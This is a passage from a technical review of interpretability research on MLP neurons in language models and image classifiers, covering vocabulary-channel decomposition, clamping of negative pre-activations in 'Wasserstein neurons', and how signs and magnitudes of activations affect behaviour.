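Depletion appears mostly in late layers in gated models, but in older models it seems to appear mostly in early layers. In GPT-2, which uses GELU, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons with strongly opposed input and output weights in the first quarter of the network. In OPT, which uses ReLU, the early token detectors that Voita and colleagues described mostly remove information about the tokens they detect. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models have a quite different internal structure.

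The comparison can't show that the activation function is responsible. GPT-2 and OPT differ from Llama and OLMo in training data, training length, normalisation and how they represent word positions, as well as in their MLP layers. If the MLP layer is the cause, gating is a better candidate than smoothness, because GPT-2 has a smooth function and still resembles OPT. The OPT evidence is also different in kind, because Voita and colleagues selected neurons by the tokens that activate them, and such neurons don't necessarily have opposite input and output weights.

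Even for GPT-2, findings about depth depend on which neurons are counted. Oh and colleagues found that the share of neurons with broadly opposed input and output weights rises with depth in GPT-2 small. The early neurons that Gurnee and colleagues describe have strongly opposed weights, a stricter condition, although hardly any cosines in GPT-2 fall below about −0.8. Depletion also differs from suppression, which Gurnee and colleagues define by output weights alone. GPT-2's suppression neurons appear late in the network, usually after the neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens.

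Oh and colleagues also trained their own models, which give a cleaner comparison. In plain GELU models with four to twelve blocks, almost no neurons in the early blocks had input and output weights pointing the same way, except for some in the first block of the deepest model. In the second half of the network, between a quarter and a half did. This is roughly the opposite of the pattern in the 12 gated models. In the two larger GELU models, the weights gave the right sign for 96% to 99% of neurons. A SwiGLU model trained in the same way, and the same size as one of these two, developed the same disagreement between weights and behaviour as OLMo-1B.

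So part of the contrast between old and new models is probably real in the weights, but it doesn't carry over directly to what the neurons do. Judging by the weights, the first block of OLMo-1B strengthens what it reads, while early blocks of plain models weaken it. But when the response is measured, OLMo-1B's first block also weakens what it reads, as the early blocks of plain models do.

### Splitting a weight vector into vocabulary channels

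Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, but a cosine treats each weight vector as a single direction with a single meaning. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* names such neurons as one of the main obstacles to reading a network directly from its weights, because the same neuron contributes to different features in different contexts.

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy and colleagues try to separate these meanings. Their method, ROTATE, uses the model's unembedding matrix, which converts a residual stream vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They observed that neurons known to carry a single concept give extreme scores to a few tokens and unremarkable scores to the rest, so their scores have high kurtosis. The median single-concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same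 layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

ROTATE searches for directions near a neuron's weight vector w that have this property:

1. Start with w and a random reflection, which turns w into another vector v of the same length.
2. Convert v into token scores and calculate their kurtosis.
3. Adjust the reflection by gradient descent to minimise −λ · log(1 + kurtosis) + 1 − cos(v, w). The first term favours directions with a few extreme tokens, the cosine keeps v close to w, and λ sets the balance.
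4. Save v as a "vocabulary channel", then mask the tokens whose scores are furthest from the average, so that the next search has to find a different set.
5. Repeat, for a total of 50 searches per weight vector.

A neuron that responds to several topics should end up with channels for each of them. Together, the channels reconstruct the original weight vector with a cosine above 0.95. The search needs no text and no runs of the model, but the descriptions do need text. Avrahamy and colleagues generated them by giving a language model each channel's top 50 tokens and the passages that best matched the channel.

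They tested 100 random neurons in each of four layers. For each channel, a language model wrote 40 examples that fitted its description and 40 that didn't. The channel passed if the fitting examples gave significantly higher activations. The faithfulness score is the share of channels that passed, and the completeness score measures how much of the neuron's activation range the channels explain. The baselines used the features from existing sparse autoencoders that best matched the neuron's weights.

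| Model and layer | Faithfulness, ROTATE | Faithfulness, best SAE baseline | Completeness, ROTATE | Completeness, best SAE baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

Random channels scored between 0.17 and 0.25 for faithfulness and 0.20 for completeness. ROTATE did better than the baselines in every layer, but more than half of its channels in Gemma failed the test. The baselines were at a disadvantage because they were sparse autoencoders trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to decompose weight vectors. Two simpler methods that work directly on the weights did no better than chance in Gemma.

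Avrahamy and colleagues also removed one channel at a time from a neuron's weight vector. The neuron stopped responding to texts that matched the removed channel but still responded to others. This is good evidence that the channels control when the neuron is active, but it doesn't show whether the model needs the neuron.

Explaining a gated neuron means explaining both when it is active and what it does. Avrahamy and colleagues applied ROTATE to w_gate and w_out. When the gate value is positive, the sign of the activation depends on w_in, so the channels of w_gate can't show whether the neuron will add or subtract w_out. The channels of w_out show the effect in either case. Adding w_out promotes the channels' highest-scoring tokens and suppresses their lowest-scoring ones, and subtracting it does the reverse.

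In principle, ROTATE works equally well on w_in, whose channels could supply the missing direction that separates the two cases. For example, in the Llama neuron that seems to distinguish east from west, w_gate might have channels for American regions while w_in separates the eastern regions from the western ones. Testing such an account would require counting strong negative activations as responses. The faithfulness test used each example's highest activation, so it can count a text that drives the neuron strongly negative as a failure even when the channel correctly identified what opened the gate.

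## Removing or inverting negative values in trained language models

Weights and recordings show how a negative gate value would affect a neuron's output, but not whether the model relies on that effect. To test this, researchers have to change only the negative values in a trained model and measure what it can still do. Kong and colleagues ran the most direct experiment of this kind, setting negative pre-activations to zero in about 1% of the neurons of several language models. Two of the models then did little better than chance on a standard grammar test. Kong and colleagues conclude that language models use negative pre-activations for syntax. The experiment is good evidence that these trained models depend on small negative outputs, but weaker evidence about what the outputs are for.

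In the 2025 workshop paper *Input differentiation via negative computation*, Kong, Ning and Shavit reported that restricting negative values made models worse, and that the neurons involved used these values to tell similar inputs apart.

### Wasserstein neurons

Kong and colleagues didn't choose their neurons at random. Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, had noticed that most neurons have pre-activations that roughly follow a normal distribution, while a few in every MLP layer have very irregular ones. To find these few, they shift and rescale each neuron's pre-activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and then calculate

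WD = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(q)| dq

Here F⁻¹(q) is the value below which a share q of the neuron's rescaled pre-activations fall, and Φ⁻¹(q) is the corresponding value for a standard normal distribution. The Wasserstein distance is the average gap between the two, and it is 0 if the pre-activations are perfectly normally distributed. In Llama-2-7B, a randomly chosen neuron had a distance of 0.050 and an irregular one had 0.524. For comparison, a neuron that took only two values, equally often, would have a distance of about 0.54.

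Kong and colleagues calculated the distance on Wikipedia text and usually worked with the top 1% of neurons in each layer. They used the pre-activation in Pythia, which has plain layers, and the gate value in Llama, Mistral and Qwen3. Rescaling removes the mean, so the distance doesn't depend on where zero lies, and a neuron with an irregular positive side scores the same as its mirror image. A high distance therefore isn't evidence that a neuron uses its negative values.

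The reason for caring about these neurons is that they seem to give very different pre-activations to similar inputs. Sawmya and colleagues measure this with mapping difficulty. For many pairs of inputs x_i and x_j with pre-activations y_i and y_j, they take the average of

(|y_i − y_j| / median output difference) ÷ (‖x_i − x_j‖ / largest input difference)

The ratio is large when two nearby inputs end up far apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 1% of neurons by Wasserstein distance are largely the same as the top 1% by mapping difficulty. Kong and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one, and got between 0.67 and 0.83 in every layer. The overlap of Wasserstein distance with skewness was 0.24 to 0.53, and with kurtosis below 0.3.

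Some of this agreement is built into the formulas. If output differences were unrelated to input differences, a neuron's mapping difficulty would be the mean of its output differences divided by their median, times a number that is the same for every neuron in the layer. The ratio of mean to median is about 1.18 for a normal distribution and higher for a neuron with most values close together and a few far away. So an irregular distribution can raise mapping difficulty even if the neuron does nothing special with similar inputs. Plots of individual pairs are better evidence, and for the example neurons they show nearby inputs with very different pre-activations.

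The model clearly depends on these neurons. Sawmya and colleagues took 3% of the neurons in every MLP matrix of Llama-3-8B and set most of their weights to zero. This did far more harm when they chose the neurons by Wasserstein distance than when they chose them at random. It also did more harm than when they chose the neurons with the largest average outputs, the most variable outputs or the largest weights.

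### The shape of the distributions in OPT and Pythia

The link to negative values comes from comparing two models of similar size. The irregular part of a Wasserstein neuron's distribution is above zero in OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU, and below zero in Pythia 1.4B, which uses GELU. Kong and colleagues illustrate this with neurons from the second MLP layer of each model, and say that ReLU models have no comparable structure on the negative side.

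The contrast is consistent with how the two functions treat negative values. ReLU maps all negative pre-activations to zero, so differences between them don't directly affect the loss, whereas GELU preserves some of these differences. But OPT and Pythia differ in more than their activation functions, and GELU doesn't force the irregular part of the distribution below zero. In GPT-2, which also uses GELU, the universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found have their long tails on the positive side.

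### Setting negative pre-activations to zero

For each selected neuron, Kong and colleagues replace the pre-activation a with max(a, 0) just before the activation function. GELU and SiLU both output 0 at 0, so when the pre-activation is negative, the neuron adds nothing, just as a ReLU neuron does. They leave positive pre-activations, the weights and all other neurons unchanged.

In a gated layer, this clamp sets the whole activation to zero whenever the gate value is negative, regardless of the linear value. The activations it removes can be positive or negative. The results for Llama, Mistral and Qwen3 therefore don't cover the strong negative activations produced when a positive gate value is multiplied by a negative linear value.

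In Llama 3.1 8B, 1% of neurons means 143 of the 14,336 in each layer, or about 4,600 in the whole model. Kong and colleagues compared the clamp on these neurons with two controls:

- **Random control:** the same clamp on an equal number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer.
- **Perplexity-matched control:** the same clamp on the neurons with the lowest Wasserstein distances, adding more of them until perplexity is as high as with the Wasserstein neurons.

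Clamping the negative outputs of the 2% of neurons with the highest Wasserstein distance from a normal distribution doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral. In Qwen3, doubling it took 5%. Clamping random neurons had much less effect. To match the damage from clamping the top 1%, Kong and colleagues had to clamp the most normal 20% or so of neurons in Qwen3, 35% to 40% in Llama and 50% in Mistral. So the negative outputs of a few neurons each matter far more than those of a typical neuron.

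### Grammar scores

Both grammar tests use pairs of slightly different sentences, one grammatical and one not. The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs and covers 13 broad areas of grammar. TSE (Targeted Syntactic Evaluation) has about 350,000 pairs but covers only three areas: agreement between subject and verb, reflexive pronouns such as "themselves", and words such as "ever" that need a negative or similar context.

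| Model | Test | Unchanged | 1% Wasserstein | Perplexity-matched | 1% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |

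On TSE, Llama and Mistral lost about 85% of their advantage over guessing. In the matched control, clamping a third or more of the ordinary neurons raised perplexity by as much but left TSE scores slightly higher than before, so the rise in perplexity alone doesn't explain the loss. Selecting the top 1% of neurons by mapping difficulty instead of Wasserstein distance gave the same pattern in Llama.

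The damage is much smaller on BLiMP, where Llama kept 88% of its advantage over guessing and Mistral kept 84%. A model that had lost syntax in general should do badly on both tests, so the clamp probably disrupts certain constructions and leaves most of grammar intact. The results by area support this. When Kong and colleagues clamped only some of Llama's layers, BLiMP errors rose sharply for ellipsis (leaving out words that the listener can fill in) and subject-verb agreement, but less for determiner-noun agreement and the rules on what pronouns can refer to. TSE covers so few areas that failing in one lowers the total score a lot.

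The effect is weak in Qwen3 on both tests. Its BLiMP score fell by 1.9 points with the Wasserstein neurons clamped and by 1.2 points with the matched control, a difference of 0.7 points. Each score has a standard error of 0.1 to 0.2 points.

Kong and colleagues also looked at which words became harder for Llama to predict. Compared with the matched control, the extra difficulty fell on determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles, not on nouns, main verbs, adjectives or adverbs. They first subtracted the overall difference between the two conditions, so some word classes had to be above zero and others below. The result therefore shows where the two kinds of damage differ, and nouns may also have become harder to predict.

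### Other abilities

If the negative values serve syntax in particular, clamping them should harm other abilities less. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, on eight tests that don't target grammar. "W" is the clamp on the top 1% by Wasserstein distance and "M" is the perplexity-matched control.

| Test | Llama W | Llama M | Mistral W | Mistral M | Qwen3 W | Qwen3 M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
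| ARC Challenge (hard science questions) | −4.8 | −15.3 | +0.1 | −8.8 | −5.4 | −2.7 |
| ARC Easy (easier science questions) | −4.9 | −20.7 | −1.2 | −13.0 | −4.5 | −2.0 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | −7.2 | −15.1 | −2.3 | −10.7 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | −3.6 | −9.5 | −1.0 | −7.9 | +0.2 | −3.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | −2.4 | −4.6 | −0.4 | −5.5 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
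| SciQ (school science) | +0.8 | −9.3 | +1.1 | −10.3 | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −5.4 | −2.3 | −1.2 | +3.5 | −1.4 | +2.5 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | −3.5 | −7.6 | −2.8 | −12.3 | −3.3 | −4.2 |
| Average | −3.9 | −10.6 | −1.0 | −8.1 | −2.0 | −1.7 |

Kong and colleagues call the overall pattern a double dissociation. In neuropsychology, this means that one injury harms ability A much more than ability B and a different injury does the opposite, which suggests that the two abilities depend on different parts. The term fits the Mistral results well. The Wasserstein clamp lowered TSE by 30 points and the average of the other tests by one point, while the matched control left TSE unharmed and lowered the other tests by eight points.

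Llama shows the same pattern on TSE, but on BLiMP it lost 3.7 points, about as much as its average loss on the tests unrelated to grammar. So the case for a specific effect on grammar in Llama depends almost entirely on TSE.

Qwen3 is an exception. The Wasserstein clamp did more harm than the matched control on four of the eight other tests, including both sets of ARC questions, and slightly more on average. In that model, the clamp was worse than the control for most purposes, including grammar. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the models vary and note that Qwen3 still lost more on grammar than elsewhere. That is true of TSE, but Qwen3's BLiMP score fell by about as much as the average of the other tests.

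The earlier sparsification experiments also suggest that these neurons are not only for grammar. When Sawmya and colleagues removed most of the weights of the top 3% of neurons in Llama-3-8B, scores on mathematics and general reasoning fell far more than when they did the same to random neurons. Removing weights disturbs both positive and negative values, so the positive values may serve other purposes while the negative values serve syntax, though the clamp results alone can't show this.

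### Two similar inputs, both negative

Kong and colleagues propose how negative values could help with syntax. Suppose two tokens have similar vectors in the residual stream, and a neuron has a pre-activation of −0.5 for one and −4 for the other. After GELU, the outputs are about −0.154 and −0.0001. The neuron therefore subtracts a small multiple of w_out from the first token's vector and almost nothing from the second's, which makes it easier for later layers to tell the tokens apart. With ReLU or the clamp, both outputs are 0, so this neuron no longer helps distinguish them.

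Kong and colleagues' main example is neuron 5176 in the second MLP layer of Pythia 1.4B. They drew 2,000 random tokens from Wikipedia text, formed 1,000 pairs, and ranked the pairs by how far apart the neuron placed them relative to the distance between the inputs. In eight of the top ten pairs, both pre-activations were negative. Most pairs involved function words, such as "for" with "the".

Other neurons in the same layer also specialise. One separates "and" from a range of other tokens, one picks out past-tense verbs, and another separates prepositions from determiners. There are also neurons for punctuation and for numerals, which are not obviously syntactic. The relevant word classes were much more common in each neuron's top 50 pairs than in the text. It would help to know the same figures for ordinary neurons, because the ranking favours pairs of inputs that are already close together.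 If function words tend to have similar vectors, they will be common in the top pairs of any neuron.

GELU also shrinks this separation. A gap of 3.5 in the pre-activations becomes a gap of 0.154 in the outputs. Because of GELU's dip, −0.5 and −1.05 give the same output, and −4 and −7 give nearly the same output. Mapping difficulty still counts all of these gaps as separation because it uses the values before GELU.

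Below its minimum at −0.752, GELU also reverses the order of its inputs, so a more negative pre-activation gives a higher output. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) examined a GELU model in which about 60% of all pre-activations were below that point.

In a gated model, the linear value can make the difference between two activations larger or smaller. SiLU turns gate values of −0.5 and −4 into −0.189 and −0.072. If the linear value is 10 for both tokens, the activations are −1.89 and −0.72, a much larger difference than GELU could produce in a plain layer. If the linear values are 4 and 10.5, the activations are almost equal. Kong and colleagues classified pairs in Llama by gate value alone, so their counts don't show how far apart the neurons' activations were.

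### Pair types by layer

To see how common the mechanism is, Kong and colleagues selected the 5% of neurons with the highest mapping difficulty in each layer of Pythia 1.4B. For each neuron, they took the 100 most separated of 1,000 pairs and classified the values in each pair as both negative, mixed or both positive. Pairs with two negative values were most common in the second layer and made up at least 30% of the classified pairs in every layer except the first. Pairs with two positive values were rare.

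These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how often each neuron is negative. If a neuron's pre-activations have a mean of zero and a symmetrical spread, its most separated pairs will nearly all be mixed, because the values furthest apart are on opposite sides of zero. If the mean is two standard deviations below zero, about 95% of randomly chosen pairs will have two negative values, and many of the most separated pairs will too. A high share of negative pairs could therefore just mean that the neuron is rarely positive. Comparing the most separated pairs with random pairs from the same neuron would correct for this.

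The same caution applies to the change during training. In the second layer of Pythia 1.4B, almost all of the most separated pairs were mixed at the start, but pairs with two negative values very quickly became common. Kong and colleagues describe this as early specialisation. A downward drift in average pre-activations would also produce this pattern, and Oh and colleagues found such a drift in the early layers of OLMo-1B.

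Llama 3.1 8B relies on the mechanism less. For this model, Kong and colleagues used a stricter selection, the top 0.5% of neurons and the 50 most separated pairs. Mixed pairs dominated at every depth, although pairs with two negative values were more common in early layers. This leaves a gap in the argument, because the mechanism is clearest in Pythia but the near-chance TSE scores come from Llama and Mistral. In Llama, most of the strong separations aren't of the type the mechanism describes.

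To connect the two, Kong and colleagues clamped the top 1% of neurons in one layer of Llama at a time. Layers with more negative pairs had larger increases in grammatical errors, and both quantities peaked in the earliest layers. They warn against reading too much into this, because the clamp doesn't treat the pair types equally:

| Pair (GELU) | Difference in output before | Difference in output after the clamp |
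|---|---|---|
| Both negative: −0.5 and −4 | 0.154 | 0 |
| Mixed: 1 and −1 | 1.000 | 0.841 |
| Both positive: 1 and 3 | 2.155 | 2.155 |

A layer with many negative pairs will therefore lose more under the clamp, regardless of what those pairs do. Kong and colleagues call the analysis suggestive rather than causal and leave interventions on a single pair type to future work.

Early layers were the most sensitive. Clamping only the first four of Llama's 32 layers raised TSE errors on words such as "ever" by 20%, while clamping any later group of four had much less effect. Errors accumulated as more groups were clamped together, especially for ellipsis and subject-verb agreement. A disturbance in an early layer passes through all the layers above it, so some of this pattern would be expected for any intervention.

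### The effect during training

Pythia's developers published checkpoints from throughout training, so Kong and colleagues could follow the same neurons over time. In most sizes of Pythia, the neurons with the highest final Wasserstein distances became distinctive within about 50 billion tokens. Their input weights changed direction faster than average early on and more slowly than average afterwards. Their average Wasserstein distance rose closely in step with the model's TSE score during training.

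That correlation alone is weak evidence, since many things increase together during training. Kong and colleagues got stronger evidence by clamping the same 5% of neurons at each checkpoint of Pythia 1.4B. The more irregular the neurons had become, the more errors the clamp caused on BLiMP and TSE. The two controls showed little or no such trend, so the model's growing dependence seems to be specific to these neurons. If the clamp had caused more errors only because later checkpoints had learned more grammar that could be disrupted, the controls should also have become more harmful over time.

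### Four changes to the activation function

In an appendix, Kong and colleagues report three other ways of changing the activation function in the selected neurons of a SiLU model, alongside the original clamp. They measured perplexity for each change and repeated it on random neurons.

| Change | Output for negative z | Output for positive z | Effect on perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove negative values | 0 | SiLU(z) | Rises far more than with random neurons |
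| Straighten the positive side | SiLU(z) | z | Hardly changes |
| Remove positive values | SiLU(z) | 0 | Rises more than when negative values are removed |
| Flip the sign of negative outputs | −SiLU(z) | SiLU(z) | Rises from 6.50 to 2277 with 2% of neurons |

Removing positive values does more harm than removing negative ones, even in neurons chosen because their negative values are supposed to be important. Kong and colleagues take this to mean that positive values carry most of the information. Interpreting a neuron only from its positive values therefore captures most of the signal but misses a smaller part that the model also needs.

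Straightening the positive side turns out to be a better control than it looks. Kong and colleagues describe it as a test of whether SiLU's curvature matters for positive inputs. But because SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z, the amount it adds to the output is

z − SiLU(z) = −SiLU(−z)

and this is exactly what the clamp adds at −z. At z = 1.278, straightening raises the output from 1.000 to 1.278. At z = −1.278, the clamp raises it from −0.278 to 0. The two changes are mirror images, equal in size and in the same direction, and applying both would turn SiLU into ReLU. One does almost nothing and the other can double perplexity. The size of the change at a given input therefore can't explain the damage. How often it applies still might, because a neuron with mostly negative gate values is affected by the clamp on most tokens and by the straightening on only a few.

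Flipping the sign of negative outputs has the largest effect. At 2% of neurons, it was even worse than removing all positive values. Kong and colleagues present this as proof that the sign itself carries essential information because, they argue, flipping keeps the size of each negative output and so largely preserves the overall size of the vectors that the normalisation steps depend on.

Flipping negative outputs moves them twice as far as clamping them to zero, so the comparison isn't even. An output of −0.27 changes by 0.27 when removed and by 0.54 when flipped. A model's loss is the logarithm of its perplexity, so doubling the perplexity adds 0.69 to the loss, while raising it from 6.50 to 2277 adds 5.86, over eight times as much. For small disturbances, the added loss typically grows with the square of the distance, which would predict a factor of four. The extra damage could mean that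 the sign itself matters. It could equally mean that a disturbance this large stops the model's later layers from working, so that simple scaling rules no longer apply.

Changes that don't target negative values can also raise perplexity into the thousands. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking three units in Gemma-7B raised perplexity from 10 to more than 10²¹. The paper counts units differently, finding over a billion in a 72-billion-parameter model, but its result shows that disabling a few components can break a model. If the top 2% by Wasserstein distance includes a few components like that, they could account for most of the increase. Flipping the neurons in small batches would show whether the damage is spread across many of them. Another useful test would be to move the outputs as far as flipping does while keeping their sign, for example by tripling the negative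 values.

### Controls that are still missing

The clamp does two things at once. It removes the differences among a neuron's negative outputs, which is the effect that the proposed mechanism is about, and it also shifts the neuron's average output upwards. Suppose a GELU neuron has a pre-activation of −0.5 on half of all tokens and −4 on the other half:

| Change | Output at −0.5 | Output at −4 | Difference | Average |
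|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.154 | −0.000 | 0.154 | −0.077 |
| Remove negative values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip the sign | 0.154 | 0.000 | 0.154, reversed | 0.077 |
| Substitute the average | −0.077 | −0.077 | 0 | −0.077 |

Only the substitution in the last row removes the differences among negative values while keeping their average. If grammar scores fell as far with this substitution as with the clamp, the loss of those differences would explain the drop. If the scores mostly recovered, the model would depend more on the average than on the differences. In a gated layer, the same test would replace SiLU's output for negative gate values with its average over those values, and still multiply by the linear value.

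Kong and colleagues don't report such a test, and the flip can't replace it because it moves the average twice as far as the clamp does. The concern is plausible because Oh and colleagues found many neurons with a negative average gate value in early SwiGLU layers, where the clamp does the most harm. Such neurons contribute something on most tokens, and later layers will have adapted to that contribution during training.

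Other studies commonly replace values with their mean. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) did this to GPT-2 neurons that feed induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue repeated text. It compared each group of neurons with five random sets that matched its number of neurons in every layer. Replacing the values of the 1,000 most strongly connected neurons removed 19.5% of the model's benefit from repetition, while doing the same to the random sets typically removed 0.1%.

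A second gap is that nobody has shown that grammar depends more on the negative values of Wasserstein neurons than on their positive values. The grammar experiments clamp only negative values, in different sets of neurons. The experiments that compare negative with positive values use one set of neurons and report only perplexity. Disturbing either side of Wasserstein neurons may harm the model's handling of certain constructions. One could test this by removing positive values from just enough of these neurons to match the perplexity under the negative clamp, then running TSE.

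Studies of particular grammatical constructions give some reason to expect that positive activations matter. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) lists neurons for subject-verb agreement whose average activation is between 0.7 and 2.9 for one grammatical number and between −0.05 and −0.11 for the other. Setting negative activations to zero would preserve nearly all of that difference.

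The perplexity-matched control is also limited because it spreads many small changes over 20% to 50% of the neurons, while the main intervention concentrates larger effects in 1%. These are different kinds of damage even when the resulting perplexity is the same. A closer match would be a small set of neurons with ordinary distributions whose negative outputs have an equally large effect on the residual stream. Sawmya and colleagues used similar controls in their sparsification tests, selecting neurons by the mean and variance of their outputs.

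### Follow-up work and retraining

No independent group seems to have published a replication of the clamp experiments. The main follow-up has some of the same authors and tests a related idea. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) studies pruning, which makes models smaller by setting weights to zero. Standard pruning methods are designed to keep the weights that produce large values. The paper's method is also designed to keep the weights that a neuron needs to separate similar inputs. Removing 65% of the weights in Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 5.12 to 18.81 with a standard method called Wanda, and to 13.17 with the paper's version of Wanda.

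The improvement came mainly from the gate weights. In a test that pruned one matrix type at a time, the new criterion lowered perplexity by 0.12 for the gate weights and by less than 0.01 for the weights that produce the linear value. This supports the view that differences between pre-activations matter, particularly when they pass through SiLU. But the criterion treats a difference between two positive values the same as one between two negative values, so its success isn't evidence that negative values in particular matter.

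Even a well-controlled intervention can only show what an already trained model depends on. Llama 7B lost little accuracy when Mirzadeh and colleagues switched it to ReLU and trained it further. Kong and colleagues suggest that their results may explain why such conversions don't fully recover the original performance. The extent of the recovery is more striking, given that clamping 2% of neurons without retraining can double perplexity.

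*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) found a similar contrast for positive values. It removed, capped or weakened the large positive outputs of SiLU in small trained SwiGLU models, and each change made every model worse. Yet models trained from the start with a gate function that falls off again at high inputs predicted text almost as well as normal ones. Negative outputs may likewise be essential only to networks trained with them.

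## Comparing networks trained with different activation functions

To test how the activation function affects what a network learns, researchers can train several networks on the same data and change only the function or the layer type. Kong and colleagues' clamp cannot show what a network would have learned with a different function, and neither can a comparison of existing models such as OPT and Pythia. Training several networks is practical mainly when they are small, so most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, networks trained on arithmetic, and tiny language models.

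### Classifying images from signs alone

Göring and colleagues trained 540 image classifiers with ReLU, GELU, SiLU or tanh. They used three kinds of network (plain feedforward networks, ResNets and vision transformers), three image datasets, five training-set sizes and three random starting points. They split each output into a sign and a magnitude and asked whether classification depends on the sign or the magnitude. This matters for interpreting neurons because a list of top-activating examples ranks inputs by magnitude.

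Their first test uses no magnitudes at all:

1. For every training image, record whether each output of the last hidden layer is positive (+1) or not (−1).
2. Do the same for a test image.
3. Find the 15 training images whose lists of signs differ from the test image's list in the fewest places.
4. Give the test image the most common class among those 15.

In wide, deep networks, using the signs alone was about as accurate as using the network itself, whichever activation function the network had. For example, a SiLU network with ten layers of 1,024 neurons correctly classified 83.0% of a sample of house-number photos, and the signs alone gave between 82% and 83%. In narrow or shallow networks, the signs were noticeably less accurate than the network.

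The result shows that the signs contain enough information to classify an image, but not that the network uses them. There is also a geometric reason to expect this result. If many randomly oriented boundaries pass through the origin, the share that separate two vectors is proportional to the angle between the vectors. A long list of signs can therefore preserve which images are similar even if no single sign means anything. Running the same test with magnitudes alone would help.

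In the vision transformers, the signs came from the residual stream after the last block, not from MLP neurons. The test therefore provides no evidence about individual neurons in the kind of network closest to a language model.

### Flipping signs and randomising magnitudes

To test how much the networks rely on the signs and magnitudes of their hidden outputs, Göring and colleagues intervened on a plain network and a ResNet-18, each trained once with every activation function. In the sign flip, they reversed the signs of randomly chosen outputs in every hidden layer, kept the magnitudes, and let the errors spread through later layers. In the magnitude replacement, they first ran the network normally and stored all its signs. They then replaced the magnitudes with the absolute values of random draws from a standard normal distribution and restored the stored signs at every layer.

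| Network | Accuracy after flipping 20% of signs | Effect of randomising all magnitudes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, all four functions | About 10%, which is chance | Accuracy stays at 93% to 95% |
| Plain, ReLU | About 10% | Falls by about 36 points |
| Plain, GELU | About 10% | Falls by about 34 points |
| Plain, SiLU | About 10% | Falls by about 32 points |
| Plain, tanh | About 10% | Falls by about 2 points |

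Göring and colleagues conclude that classification depends far more on signs than on magnitudes, but their two interventions aren't symmetric. They let flipped signs disturb every later layer, whereas they restore the signs at each step when they replace magnitudes with random ones. They argue that random magnitudes would otherwise change later signs, so the test would no longer isolate magnitudes. That is true, but flipped signs also change later magnitudes, and the researchers let those changes spread.

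For a rough estimate of how much this could matter, suppose a layer's outputs are normally distributed around zero. Flipping a random 20% of the signs gives a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the original vector, and randomising every magnitude gives 0.64, so the two changes do about equal damage within one layer. But if the flips multiplied the cosine by 0.6 in each of six layers, it would fall below 0.05, whereas restoring the signs prevents the damage from building up.

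The repair also makes the replacement a narrower test than it sounds. When all magnitudes in a plain network are random, the final classification step receives only the correct signs of the last hidden layer, multiplied by new random numbers. The experiment therefore tests whether that step can classify from correct signs and random magnitudes, which is close to what the nearest-neighbour test had already shown. A fairer comparison would either let both kinds of error spread or repair both.

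### What a flip does to a silent ReLU neuron

The interventions also have different effects depending on the activation function. Göring and colleagues count an output of zero as negative, so a ReLU neuron that is off has the sign −1 and the magnitude 0. Flipping its sign leaves its output at 0, so the neuron stays off. Flipping the sign of an active ReLU neuron makes its output negative, which ReLU can never produce. This reverses the neuron's contribution instead of switching it off.

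The next table follows from their definitions. For the random magnitude it uses 0.8, which is the average.

| Function and pre-activation | Normal output | After a sign flip | After magnitude replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| ReLU, −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| GELU, 1 | 0.84 | −0.84 | 0.8 |
| GELU, −1 | −0.16 | 0.16 | −0.8 |
| SiLU, 1 | 0.73 | −0.73 | 0.8 |
| SiLU, −1 | −0.27 | 0.27 | −0.8 |
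| tanh, 1 | 0.76 | −0.76 | 0.8 |
| tanh, −1 | −0.76 | 0.76 | −0.8 |

Replacing magnitudes barely changes the typical tanh output, but it changes a ReLU output of zero to a strongly negative one. This fits the order of the losses in the plain networks, which Göring and colleagues explain by the functions' even parts. ReLU's 36-point loss may therefore come as much from adding large negative outputs as from losing information about magnitudes.

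Their theoretical analysis uses a less drastic version of the test, which replaces each magnitude in the last hidden layer with the neuron's average magnitude for that sign. Each neuron then has two possible outputs, and an inactive ReLU neuron still outputs zero. In wide, deep SiLU networks, the resulting classifier agreed with the full network on more than 90% of test images. With only one hidden layer, the two often disagreed, even in very wide networks.

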